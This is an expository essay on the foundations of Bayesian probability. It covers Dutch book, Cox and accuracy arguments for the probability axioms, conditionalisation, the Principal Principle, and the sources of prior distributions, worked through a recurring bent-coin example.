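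These values are called utilities, and they make it possible to measure her other beliefs. If Ann is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if X happens and C if it does not, her degree of belief in X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u stands for utility. So if a prize worth 0.7 to her is exactly as attractive as "the concert if the bent coin lands heads, the book if it lands tails", her probability for heads is 0.7. Ramsey showed that beliefs measured in this way obey the axioms, provided that the preferences themselves are consistent and rich enough. Savage proved a similar result in 1954 from his own conditions on preference. One of them is that preferences do not run in a circle. Anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits their choices.

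That uniqueness depends on the rule of expected utility. Under a different rule for combining beliefs with desires, the same choices can fit degrees of belief that break the axioms, and critics ask why the ones that obey the axioms should count as what the person really believes. It is also unclear whether belief needs desire at all. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Zen monk who has opinions about the world but no desires. It would be strange to conclude that he has no degrees of belief.

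Defining a belief by betting prices confuses the belief with evidence about it, much as finite frequentists do when they define a probability as an actual frequency. Ramsey called the betting method "fundamentally sound" but listed its limits, and it seems best to follow him and treat a price as a rough measurement of a belief. The drawback is that an argument about prices no longer applies automatically to beliefs.

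### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*. In the same passage, which the psychologist Wagenmakers reprints and annotates in *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, de Finetti compares objective probability to phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches. He meant that a probability describes somebody's uncertainty about, for example, a coin, and is not a property of the coin, as its mass is. The uncertainty may concern the future, the past or even arithmetic. He thought that someone who cannot tell whether a table of digits is random or comes from the decimal expansion of π should have the same opinion about the next digit in either case.

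In a 2024 essay in *Nature*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter concluded that probability probably does not exist, but that it is useful to act as if it does. In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, Costa (2026) objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti saw it as the logic of coherent belief, and so not optional. The two positions are less opposed than Costa suggests, because a person can regard physical probabilities as a useful fiction and still think that their own beliefs have to obey the rules of probability.

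D'Agostini offers an example to those who insist that probability is a property of the world. Six boxes that look identical hold five balls each. One has no white balls, another has one, and so on up to five. Someone picks a box at random, draws a white ball and puts it back. The probability that the next ball is white was 50% before the draw and is now 73%, although nothing in the box has changed. If the person keeps drawing from this box and replacing the ball each time, the frequency of white will settle near 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. None of these is 73%, which describes what the person knows about the box.

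A frequentist can answer, as Vervoort did with Jaynes's machines, that the repetition should include the choice of box. Among many repetitions in which the first ball is white, the second is white in 11 out of 15, or 73%. Even so, the example shows that not every probability is a property of the particular object in front of us. It does not establish de Finetti's stronger claim, since the box in hand still has a fixed proportion of white balls, which determines how often white is drawn from it in the long run. Many Bayesians think that such physical probabilities exist as well as degrees of belief.

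### Sure losses

Suppose Ann puts a price of 60p on a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p on one that pays £1 if it does not. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and receives £1 whatever the weather. If her prices were 40p each, someone could buy both tickets from her for 80p and she would owe £1. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

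Each axiom rules out a particular kind of bad bet. If Ann's price for a ticket is negative, she will pay someone to take it and may have to pay out on it as well. If she prices a ticket on a certainty at 90p, she will sell it for 90p and then hand over £1. The addition rule covers events that cannot both happen, such as getting a 1 and getting a 2 on one roll of a die. Together, a ticket on 1 and a ticket on 2 pay the same as one ticket on "1 or 2". If Ann's prices for the separate tickets add up to more than her price for the combined one, a bookmaker can sell her the separate tickets, buy the combined one from her and keep the difference. If they add up to less, the bookmaker reverses each trade.

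The formula for conditional probability, which appears among Kolmogorov's rules as a definition, follows from the same reasoning. Let q be Ann's price for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens, on the understanding that she gets her money back if B does not happen. In every case this ticket pays the same as a ticket worth 1 on "A and B" together with a ticket worth q on "not B". The prices therefore have to match:

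q = P(A ∩ B) + q(1 − P(B)), so q = P(A ∩ B) / P(B).

By the Dutch book theorem, if someone's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees them a loss. This alone would be no reason to obey the axioms, because obeying them might not prevent a guaranteed loss. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, remarks that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule, since those who keep it die too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. At such prices every bet has an expected gain of zero, and so does any combination of bets, but a combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain.

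Hájek also noticed that reversing all the bets guarantees the incoherent person a win. If sure losses are a reason to obey the axioms, sure gains seem an equally good reason to break them. But coherent people can make sure gains too, for example by paying 90p for a ticket that is certain to pay £1. Only incoherent people will accept a sure loss through bets that each look fair or better to them.

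Taken literally, the argument is weak. Ann may never meet a bookmaker who knows her prices, and if she does, she can decline to bet. Even if she loses money, that is a practical misfortune, which doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with her beliefs. Hájek borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a thought police tortures everyone whose beliefs break the axioms. People would then have an excellent reason to obey the axioms, but that reason would have nothing to do with the truth about rain.

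Most defenders now regard the bets as a way of exposing an inconsistency. Ramsey thought that a person who broke the rules would choose differently depending on the form in which the options came, "which would be absurd". Ann values the two rain tickets at £1.20 when she considers them separately, and at £1 if she notices that one of them is bound to win, so she has put two values on the same thing. This is a better argument, but it assumes that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their separate values. Someone with £4 who needs £2 for the bus could reasonably accept either of two £2 bets but not both. Measuring the prizes in utility instead of money avoids that problem. But utility is usually defined through a theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's, which already concludes that beliefs obey the axioms, so the argument from bets is no longer needed.

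The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* mentions another assumption, which the philosopher Brian Hedden pointed out. Calling a bet fair when its expected value is zero already assumes that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, which is a good part of what the argument is meant to establish. The entry concludes that, given an idealised link between beliefs and the value of gambles, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates their options. This seems about right, though anyone who doubts the link can also doubt that conclusion.

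### Arguments without bets

The American physicist Richard Cox published a derivation in 1946 that involves neither money nor preferences. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, on given information, is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Let F be the function that does the combining, so that if A has plausibility x and B given A has plausibility y, then "A and B" has plausibility F(x, y). There are two ways to build up "A and B and C", since one can begin by joining A to B or by joining B to C. They lead to the same proposition, so they must give the same number:

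F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication has this property. Cox showed that if F is smooth and increasing, every other solution is multiplication on a different scale. Odds are a familiar example of a different scale, since odds of 3 to 1 express the same confidence as a probability of 0.75. A similar argument about "not" shows that we can choose the scale so that the plausibilities of A and "not A" sum to 1. On this scale, plausibilities obey the rules of probability for finitely many propositions.

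Cox's theorem falls short of proving that probability is the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty, though people sometimes present it as such a proof. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample with finitely many propositions, so the theorem needs enough propositions to fill up the scale of plausibility. It also assumes that plausibility is a single number, which excludes rival theories from the start. In Dempster–Shafer theory, which Weisberg counts among Bayesianism's closest competitors, the evidence may support A to degree 0.3 and "not A" to degree 0.2, leaving the remaining 0.5 uncommitted. The support for A does not determine the support for "not A", so a follower of that theory has no reason to accept Cox's premises.

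The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent beliefs are needlessly far from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of an incoherent person who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Suppose the two degrees of belief are 0.6 and 0.4, and inaccuracy is the squared distance between each belief and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), added up over the two propositions. If Eliot wrote more than six novels, the inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she wrote exactly six it is 0.72, and if she wrote five or fewer it is 0.52. Someone who believed both propositions to degree 0.5 would have an inaccuracy of 0.50 in all three cases. So the incoherent person could get closer to the truth by switching to 0.5 for both, however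 many novels Eliot wrote.

Joyce, generalising a theorem of de Finetti's, showed that for any incoherent set of beliefs about finitely many propositions, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however things turn out. But the result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. Suppose three runners are equally matched and one of them must win. If we measure inaccuracy by distance from the truth instead of squared distance, someone who gives each runner a probability of one third has a total inaccuracy of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives each a probability of 0, which is incoherent because one of them is certain to win, has an inaccuracy of only 1. By this measure, the incoherent beliefs are more accurate whichever runner wins.

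Defenders therefore have to explain why plain distance is the wrong measure. Joyce's original answer was a list of conditions that any measure of inaccuracy should meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most versions of the argument now assume strictly proper scoring rules, under which anyone with coherent beliefs expects them to be more accurate than any others. This is a fair requirement, since without it coherent people would have a reason to change their beliefs before any evidence came in. But a sceptic can reply that it protects coherent beliefs in particular, when the question was whether they deserve that protection.

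### An infinite lottery

De Finetti was the leading advocate of the betting argument, and he thought that it supported only the finite addition rule. Suppose a lottery selects one positive whole number, with no bias towards any of them. If each number had the same positive probability, however tiny, enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each must have probability 0, although one of them is certain to win. Under countable additivity, the probabilities would then add up to 0 instead of 1, which is the same conflict that arises for limiting frequencies. Countable additivity therefore forbids treating all the numbers alike, and de Finetti and Savage both thought that no principle of rational belief should do that.

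A betting argument supports the other side. A person who prices every ticket in this lottery at nothing is willing to give them all away, and will then owe £1 on the winner. But the loss requires infinitely many bets. Hájek retells a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many pieces, but not if she eats any finite number. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the others, but eating them all gets her expelled. If a sensible person can approve of every item in an infinite package and still reject the package, a Dutch book of infinitely many bets does not prove much. De Finetti's position is reasonable, though it means giving up convenient mathematics that most statisticians, including Bayesians, routinely use.

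### Changing one's mind

Everything so far concerns the beliefs a person holds at one time. Bayesian inference also needs a rule for changing them, and the usual rule is conditionalisation. When a person learns E and nothing more, their new probability for A should equal their old probability for A given E. Bayes' theorem does not imply this rule, because it relates P(A | E) to other probabilities the person holds at the same time. At that time, P(A | E) is only the person's price for a bet on A that is called off if E is false.

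The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability don't determine how a person should revise their beliefs. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, if the new beliefs obey the axioms, no bets at prices based on them can guarantee a loss, however the person arrived at them. Suppose Ann gives each number on a die a probability of one sixth, so her probability for a 1, given an odd number, is one third. She then hears that the throw was odd, but she keeps her probability for a 1 at one sixth and raises 3 and 5 to five twelfths each. Her beliefs are coherent both before and after the announcement. The only fault is in the change, because she didn't raise her probability for a 1 to one third.

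David Lewis, an American philosopher, devised a betting argument against changes like this, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It combines bets made before the news with a bet made after it. Before the announcement, a bookmaker sells Ann three tickets that are all fair by her lights:

- one that costs £2 and pays £12 if the throw was a 1;
- one that costs £2 and pays £4 if it was even;
- one that costs £1 and pays £2 if it was odd.

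She has spent £5. If the number is even, she collects £4. If it is odd, she collects £2, and the bookmaker then offers to buy back the ticket on a 1. At her new probability of one sixth she values that ticket at £2, so she sells it and ends with £4. She loses £1 either way. If she had planned to conditionalise, she would have valued the ticket at £4 after the announcement, and the bookmaker could not have guaranteed her loss by buying it back for £2. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that people who conditionalise are not open to sure losses of this kind.

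But the bookmaker has to know in advance what Ann will do. If she were going to raise the probability of a 1 to one half instead, the bookmaker would have to start by taking the opposite side of every bet. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that Lewis's argument works only against someone who has committed beforehand to revising their beliefs in some way other than conditionalisation. Someone who makes no plan and thinks again when the evidence arrives is not exposed to the bookmaker's strategy. This matters to statisticians because data can make them doubt their initial assumptions.

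It also assumes, as Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, that the things a person might learn exclude one another. Suppose that Ann will hear either "at most 4" or "at least 3", both of which are true if the throw was a 3 or a 4. Her probability for "3 or 4" is one third, and it rises to one half if she conditionalises on either statement. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on "3 or 4" from her today at a third of a pound and sell it back tomorrow at half a pound, so this time the conditionaliser is certain to lose. The natural reply is that she has misdescribed her evidence. She learned that the announcer chose to say "at most 4", and only one announcement can happen. If the announcer picks at random when both are true, her probability for "3 or 4" given that announcement is still one third. The reply works here, but she then needs an opinion about how the announcer chooses.

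Some kinds of learning do not fit the rule as stated. A glimpse of the die in poor light may leave Ann 80% sure that it shows an odd number, without making her certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey proposed that she keep her conditional probabilities and average them, weighted by her new probabilities for odd and even. Her probability of a 1 then becomes 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.27. The rule also requires that E had a positive probability beforehand, which exact measurements on a continuous scale do not have. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends both the rule and the betting argument to many such cases.

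Arguments from losses over time also support some bad advice. A person whose current beliefs do not defer to their own later ones is open to the same type of sure loss, and van Fraassen concluded that people should defer. William Talbott's counterexample is a woman who had spaghetti last night. She eats it one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and will give it a probability of 0.1. She would be foolish to doubt now what she ate, even though a bookmaker could profit from her forgetting. So a sure loss over time does not always show that someone is irrational, and conditionalisation needs other support. The best may be that someone who has learned exactly E and still accepts their old conditional judgements has nothing left to reconsider.

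### Incoherent people and coherent nonsense

Psychologists have shown many times that people violate the probability axioms, often badly. This would refute the theory if it described how people think, but Ramsey presented it as the logic of partial belief, and people's fallacies do not refute logic. The theory is still very demanding as an ideal. Under the usual axioms every logical truth has probability 1, and the same is normally taken to hold for mathematics, so a person with any doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem is incoherent, even if they have never heard that anyone proved it.

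This is a problem for de Finetti's remark about the digits of π. Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist and a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, considered a similar case, the 10,000th digit of e. He argued that the probability that this digit is a 5 is not 0.1, because the rules of mathematics make it either certain or impossible. Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti, and asks why one should take all of mathematics as given when nobody takes all of physics as given before a coin toss. That is a good question, but answering it de Finetti's way requires a weaker notion of a sure loss. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests counting only losses that occur in every case that is possible as far as the bettor knows. Under that definition, a person who gives a 5 a probability of 0.1 avoids a sure loss, but so do many people who are bad at mathematics.

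Coherent beliefs can also be absurd. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who is certain that a particular sentence in its article rules the universe. This certainty violates neither the axioms nor conditionalisation, as long as the person's other opinions fit with it. D'Agostini objects that "subjective" does not mean arbitrary, because an honest assessor takes into account everything they know, including that other people would offer different odds. This is good advice, but a person can be coherent without following it.

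Some subjectivists add a condition called regularity, which requires everything possible to have a probability above 0. Without it, a statistician could give "θ is greater than one half" a prior probability of 0, and would then still give it 0 after nine heads in twelve tosses, or nine million in twelve million, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Regularity does little to rule out absurd beliefs, because it forbids giving the ruling sentence a probability of 0 but allows 0.999.

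### Tying belief to the world

Coherence alone does not make one opinion better than another that is also coherent. Ramsey discussed a man who expects any yellow toadstool to be unwholesome. Ramsey thought the man's best degree of belief would in general be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Later writers turned this into a requirement of calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

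Calibration is worth having, but it is a modest test. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, yet the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The statistician Philip Dawid also proved that coherent people cannot expect to fail the test. And the reference class problem returns, because the fifty-year-old non-smoker with a heart condition belongs to several groups with different frequencies, and a probability could be matched to any of them.

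In 1980 Lewis proposed tying belief to physical probability, or chance, instead. His Principal Principle, in simplified form, is

C(A | the chance of A is x) = x,

where C stands for a person's degrees of belief at the beginning of their enquiries. If Ann knows only that a coin's chance of heads is 0.75, she should believe in heads to degree 0.75. The restriction to the beginning of enquiry keeps out evidence that bears on the outcome by some other route. Once she has seen the coin land heads, its chance before the toss is irrelevant.

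Bayesian statisticians who believe in chances rely on this principle constantly, usually without stating it. To use 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ as a likelihood in their own reasoning, they must, supposing θ is 0.75, have a degree of belief of 25.8% in nine heads, as the principle requires. De Finetti thought there were no chances, so he had to derive the same formula another way.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a betting argument for the Principal Principle alongside those for the axioms and for conditionalisation. In this argument the loss is only expected, not certain as in the others. If Ann knows that the chance of heads is 0.75 and sells a £1 ticket on heads for 50p, she loses 25p on average, but the coin may land tails and leave her 50p richer. The argument will persuade her only if she already thinks that the expected losses that matter are those calculated from the chances,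 which is close to accepting the principle.

Bayesians differ in how many such constraints they accept. An orthodox subjectivist in de Finetti's style requires only the axioms and conditionalisation. Others add regularity, calibration or the Principal Principle, each of which rules out some coherent opinions. The strictest view is that a given body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief in each proposition. Objective Bayesians hold that evidence or formal rules largely determine which prior is right, so a Bayesian can be more or less objective. The philosopher Jon Williamson, for instance, requires beliefs to match the evidence and otherwise to be spread as evenly as possible over the basic outcomes, but he does not claim that this always leaves a single answer.

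Ann can see before the first toss that the coin is bent, so she is sure that its chance of heads is not one half, but she does not know which side the bend favours. If she thinks it equally likely that the chance is 0.75 and that it is 0.25, the Principal Principle and the addition rule make her degree of belief in heads 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, which is one half. A subjectivist regards her equal weights as one of many permissible opinions. Williamson would recommend them because she has no evidence either way. The principle determines her degree of belief in heads when she knows the chance, and how to average over the possible chances when she does not, but it does not determine the weights.

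## Can an unknown constant have a prior probability, and where would it come from?

Someone who has just bent a coin must put prior weights on the possible values of its success rate, θ, before Bayes' theorem can turn tosses into a probability for θ. Many frequentists deny that such weights exist, because θ is a constant and has no frequency distribution.

Bayesians say that the prior probabilities of an unknown constant's possible values describe somebody's uncertainty about the constant. Frequentists who reject probabilities of that kind still give priors to many constants.

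### Constants drawn from a population

Suppose a woman's mother carries the recessive gene for haemophilia on one of her two X chromosomes, and her father does not have the disease. Whether the woman inherited the gene is already fixed, but a frequentist can still start from a prior probability of one half that she is a carrier, because half the daughters of such couples are.

Suppose she has two sons, neither of whom has haemophilia. Each son of a carrier has an even chance of being healthy. Among 800 women with her family history and two sons, about 400 are carriers, and about 100 of those have two healthy sons. The other 400 are not carriers, and all their sons are healthy. So about 100 of the 500 women with two healthy sons are carriers, and the probability that she is a carrier falls from 1/2 to 1/5. A third healthy son would lower it to 1/9.

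A frequentist can accept all of this because the woman's constant came by inheritance from a population with known proportions. Von Mises set the same condition, according to the statistician I. J. Good's *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971). Von Mises would use Bayes' theorem only if the prior consisted of physical probabilities estimated from a large sample of the wider population. Good did not count him as a Bayesian because Good reserved the word for people who think it usually makes sense to talk about the probability of a hypothesis.

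There is no such population for the coin that someone bent this morning, and a frequentist does without a prior. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the analysis can start from scratch, and adds that a frequentist can still include outside judgement as a penalty in the likelihood. For 9 successes in 12 tosses, the logarithm of the likelihood is 9 log θ + 3 log(1−θ), which peaks at θ = 0.75. A statistician who suspects that the coin is nearly fair could add 9 log θ + 9 log(1−θ), which penalises values far from one half and moves the peak to 0.6. A Bayesian would put the same judgement into a prior, but the frequentist gets only an estimate of θ from it, not a probability.

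### Estimating the prior from similar cases

A common situation falls between the known population and the single bent coin. There are many similar cases, but nobody knows the distribution of θ among them. Empirical Bayes methods estimate that distribution from the cases themselves and then use it as the prior for each one.

The calculation is easiest when the prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, and larger values of a and b give a narrower curve. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood θ⁹(1−θ)³ adds 9 to the first exponent and 3 to the second, so after 9 successes and 3 failures the posterior is Beta(a + 9, b + 3).

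Suppose nobody knows how common each degree of bend is among the bent-coin factory's coins, and the inspector tosses each of several thousand coins 12 times. The average number of heads is 6. If every coin were fair, the variance of the counts (the average squared distance from their mean) would be 3. The inspector finds a variance of about 4.57, so the coins must differ from one another. If their chances of heads follow Beta(10, 10), which puts about 95% of the coins between 0.29 and 0.71, the expected variance is also about 4.57. The inspector therefore adopts Beta(10, 10) as the prior. A coin with 9 heads then has a posterior of Beta(19, 13), with a mean of 0.594. This is well below the coin's observed proportion of 0.75, and most of the factory's coins that land heads 9 times in 12 are less bent than that proportion suggests.

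Few frequentists would object to this, since the prior estimates a real distribution, but Berger, a Bayesian, does criticize it. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), he defends priors that come from well-studied formal rules and urges caution about casual ones. He objects that empirical Bayes uses the data twice, once to find the prior and again to update it, though he thinks this does little harm unless the samples are small. He worries more that the estimated spread is often zero. If the inspector had tested only five coins and counted 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 heads, the variance of the counts would be 2.3, less than chance alone would be expected to produce in identical coins. The method would then estimate zero spread and assign all five coins the same success rate, 0.55, even though one landed heads 9 times. Berger prefers to give a and b a prior of their own and average over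 it. This avoids the false certainty, but somebody must choose the additional prior.

### Opinions, records and steadying assumptions

A statistician with only one coin can ask someone who knows about coins for a prior. This is called elicitation, and it usually means asking the expert for a few numbers and fitting a distribution to them. For example, if an engineer's best guess for θ is 0.5 and she is 95% sure that θ lies between 0.29 and 0.71, Beta(10, 10) fits her opinion. Software such as *bayprior* (2026) helps with the questioning, pools the answers of several experts and checks whether the resulting prior conflicts with the data.

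Eliciting a prior is harder than the coin example suggests. Berger took part in a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters. There was effectively no data for some of them, so the team questioned engineers. The engineers knew statistics and received extensive training, but their first ranges were much too narrow, and different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped. Berger also points out that asking someone for a range for θ and asking the same person for predictions about future tosses would almost certainly produce two different priors.

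A prior can also come from earlier data. Someone who began with a flat prior and then saw 9 heads in 18 tosses would have Beta(10, 10), which could serve as the prior for the next 12 tosses. If the earlier tosses were of a similar coin rather than the same one, the statistician might count each as a fraction of a toss. Ninety earlier tosses with 45 heads, each counted as a fifth, again give Beta(10, 10). The fraction is a judgement about how similar the coins are, and *From priors to performance* (2026) stresses that checking how far the answer depends on the prior is even more important when the prior comes from outside data. Such priors need not sound personal. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the American drug regulator's description of the prior as information from before the study, and notes that planners of conventional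 trials already use such information to decide how many patients they need.

Finally, a prior can be a modelling assumption that makes an estimate more stable. If a coin lands heads in all of its first three tosses, the likelihood is greatest at θ = 1, which implies that the coin will never land tails. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a posterior mean of 5/7. A statistician can use this prior without any particular opinion about this coin, as long as they think that extreme estimates from three tosses are usually wrong. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) describes informative priors as a guard against complicated models that fit chance features of one data set.

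A Beta(10, 10) prior has the same formula whether it summarises a factory's output, an engineer's opinion or a record of earlier tosses, or was chosen to make estimates steadier. The meaning of a posterior probability depends on where the prior came from, so readers need to know that as well as the formula.

### Formal rules and the trouble with "no opinion"

Many statisticians want a prior that adds no information to the data. The oldest proposal is to treat all possibilities alike when there is no reason to favour any of them. Keynes, who criticised this idea, named it the principle of indifference. For the coin, it gives the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Laplace's rule of succession follows from that prior. Under this rule, if an event has occurred in all of N trials, the probability that it occurs in the next is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

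But spreading probability evenly over θ spreads it unevenly over some quantities that depend on θ. Someone with no opinion about θ presumably has no opinion about θ², the chance that the coin lands heads twice in a row. θ exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ² exceeds 0.25, and the probability of this is 0.5 if θ is uniform but 0.75 if θ² is uniform. A uniform prior for θ² gives θ a density of 2θ, which favours heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a factory that makes cubes up to one foot wide. The probability that a cube is less than half a foot wide is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly over width, face area or volume.

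θ may be the natural scale for a coin, but that is already an opinion, and the principle was supposed to work without opinions.

Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can locate a parameter near a given value. For one toss of a coin it is 1/(θ(1−θ)), so a toss is more informative about a rate near 0 or 1 than about a rate near one half. Jeffreys made the prior proportional to the square root of this, which gives

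θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1/2), or Beta(1/2, 1/2).

Suppose the statistician works with φ = θ² instead. The information about φ is the information about θ times (dθ/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by dθ/dφ. A probability density is multiplied by the same factor when the variable changes from θ to φ. Applying the rule to φ and converting the result back to θ therefore gives Beta(1/2, 1/2) again, and the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 0.5 on either scale.

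A reference prior, which José-Miguel Bernardo introduced in 1979, is chosen to maximise the expected distance between prior and posterior, so that the data have as much influence as possible. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses it alongside the uniform and Jeffreys priors in a typical application. For a single success rate, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys' prior. In problems with several parameters, it depends on which parameter the statistician wants to estimate. In Berger's example, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reference prior changes if the target is μ/σ instead of μ. Jeffreys' rule depends on the experiment too, and for the bent coin it can give a different prior if the plan was to stop after a certain number of tails.

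Jaynes recommended maximum entropy, which generalises indifference to cases where something is known. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p log p, and it is largest when they are equal. Suppose a factory makes coins with success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and we know nothing else except that the average rate is 0.625. Equal probabilities would give an average of 0.5, so they are excluded. Of the distributions with the right average, the one with the greatest entropy gives the three types probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Someone still has to decide which facts count as known and which list of possibilities to use.

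All these rules are precise, but none of them captures ignorance about θ, because ignorance does not amount to any particular distribution. Statisticians have proposed more rules for harder problems without settling on a best one. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) aimed to find one prior to recommend for general use in choosing which variables belong in a model. It compared eight candidates on eight desirable properties, found none that had them all, and did not arrive at a recommendation.

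Flat priors also pose a technical problem for the many parameters that, unlike a success rate, can take any value. A flat prior over an infinite range has an infinite total instead of 1. The posterior is often still a proper distribution, but sometimes it is not. The usual precaution is to limit the range to between −K and K, where K is some large number. Berger warns that this can hide the problem without solving it, because doubling the range may then change the answer greatly.

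### Nine successes under four priors

The table shows how much the choice of prior matters for the bent coin. It gives the results for three formal priors and for Beta(10, 10), used here as the prior of a sceptic who expects coins to be nearly fair.

| Prior | Probability that θ > 0.5 before the tosses | Posterior after 9 successes in 12 | Posterior mean | Probability that θ > 0.5 after the tosses |
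|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in θ, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | Beta(10, 4) | 0.714 | 0.954 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | Beta(9.5, 3.5) | 0.731 | 0.961 |
| Uniform in θ², Beta(2, 1) | 0.75 | Beta(11, 4) | 0.733 | 0.971 |
| Sceptical, Beta(10, 10) | 0.5 | Beta(19, 13) | 0.594 | 0.859 |

The three formal priors lead to similar posteriors, which supports Berger's remark that the choice of scale is rarely a serious practical concern. The sceptic and the person with the uniform prior both began with a probability of one half that the coin favours heads, but the sceptic thought a large bias unlikely. After the same 12 tosses, fair odds that θ exceeds 0.5 are about 21 to 1 for the person with the uniform prior and 6 to 1 for the sceptic.

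On the subjective interpretation, neither analyst has made a mistake. The gap between 0.954 and 0.859 is the disagreement that remains after 12 tosses. Each can ask the other for reasons. If the sceptic has none, or cannot explain choosing Beta(10, 10) over Beta(3, 3), the uniform-prior analyst has learned little from the sceptic's number. They can also keep tossing. After 90 successes in 120 tosses, both would give a probability above 99.99%, with posterior means of 0.746 and 0.714.

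A frequentist will ask where the coin came from. If it came from the factory whose coins have θ distributed as Beta(10, 10), then 86% of the coins that give 9 heads in 12 tosses favour heads, and 0.954 is the wrong frequency, whatever anyone believes. If somebody bent the coin by hand this morning, a frequentist won't accept either number as the probability that θ exceeds 0.5. The two posterior means can still be used to estimate θ, and a frequentist can compare their errors over many experiments.

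Objective Bayesians would probably report 0.954 or 0.961, because those figures come from priors that assume as little as possible. The sceptical prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 18 earlier tosses with 9 heads, and an objective Bayesian would ask what evidence justifies adding those tosses.

### Berger and Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's paper alongside one by the statistician Michael Goldstein, with comments and replies. Berger's case is largely practical. He argues that scientists and regulators want something from statistics that at least looks objective, that most people who use statistics are not statisticians, and that experts have little time for elicitation.

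One of his examples is a version of the mammogram problem. A psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, wanted a 95% interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has a disease, when the prevalence and the test's two error rates had all been estimated from small samples. Berger suggested giving each of the three rates a Jeffreys prior, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, putting each set through Bayes' theorem and keeping the middle 95% of the results. Mossman set this up in a spreadsheet in a few hours. In a simulation, each estimate came from 20 people, the true prevalence was 10%, and the test had a 90% chance of detecting the disease and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The intervals missed the true value 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. One standard frequentist method missed it only 0.2% of the time, because its intervals were wider than they needed to be.

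In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein (2006) argues that serious scientific work needs informed judgement, and compares two experiments. Joan says she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and gets 9 cups out of 10 right. Harry says he has extrasensory perception, and correctly predicts 9 coin flips out of 10. The likelihoods are identical, but Goldstein would be fairly convinced of Joan's claim and unconvinced of Harry's.

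If the person is guessing, the probability of exactly 9 correct answers out of 10 is 10/1024, or about 1%. If the person is not guessing, and the success rate is assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/11. The result is then 9.3 times as probable if the person is not guessing, and statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. Someone who thought it a toss-up whether Joan could do it is now about 90% sure that she can. Someone who gave Harry's powers one chance in a thousand now gives them a little under 1%. Goldstein would also include the probability that Harry is cheating or that the experiment is flawed. Two people who still disagree about Harry can then see whether they differ about extrasensory perception or about his honesty.

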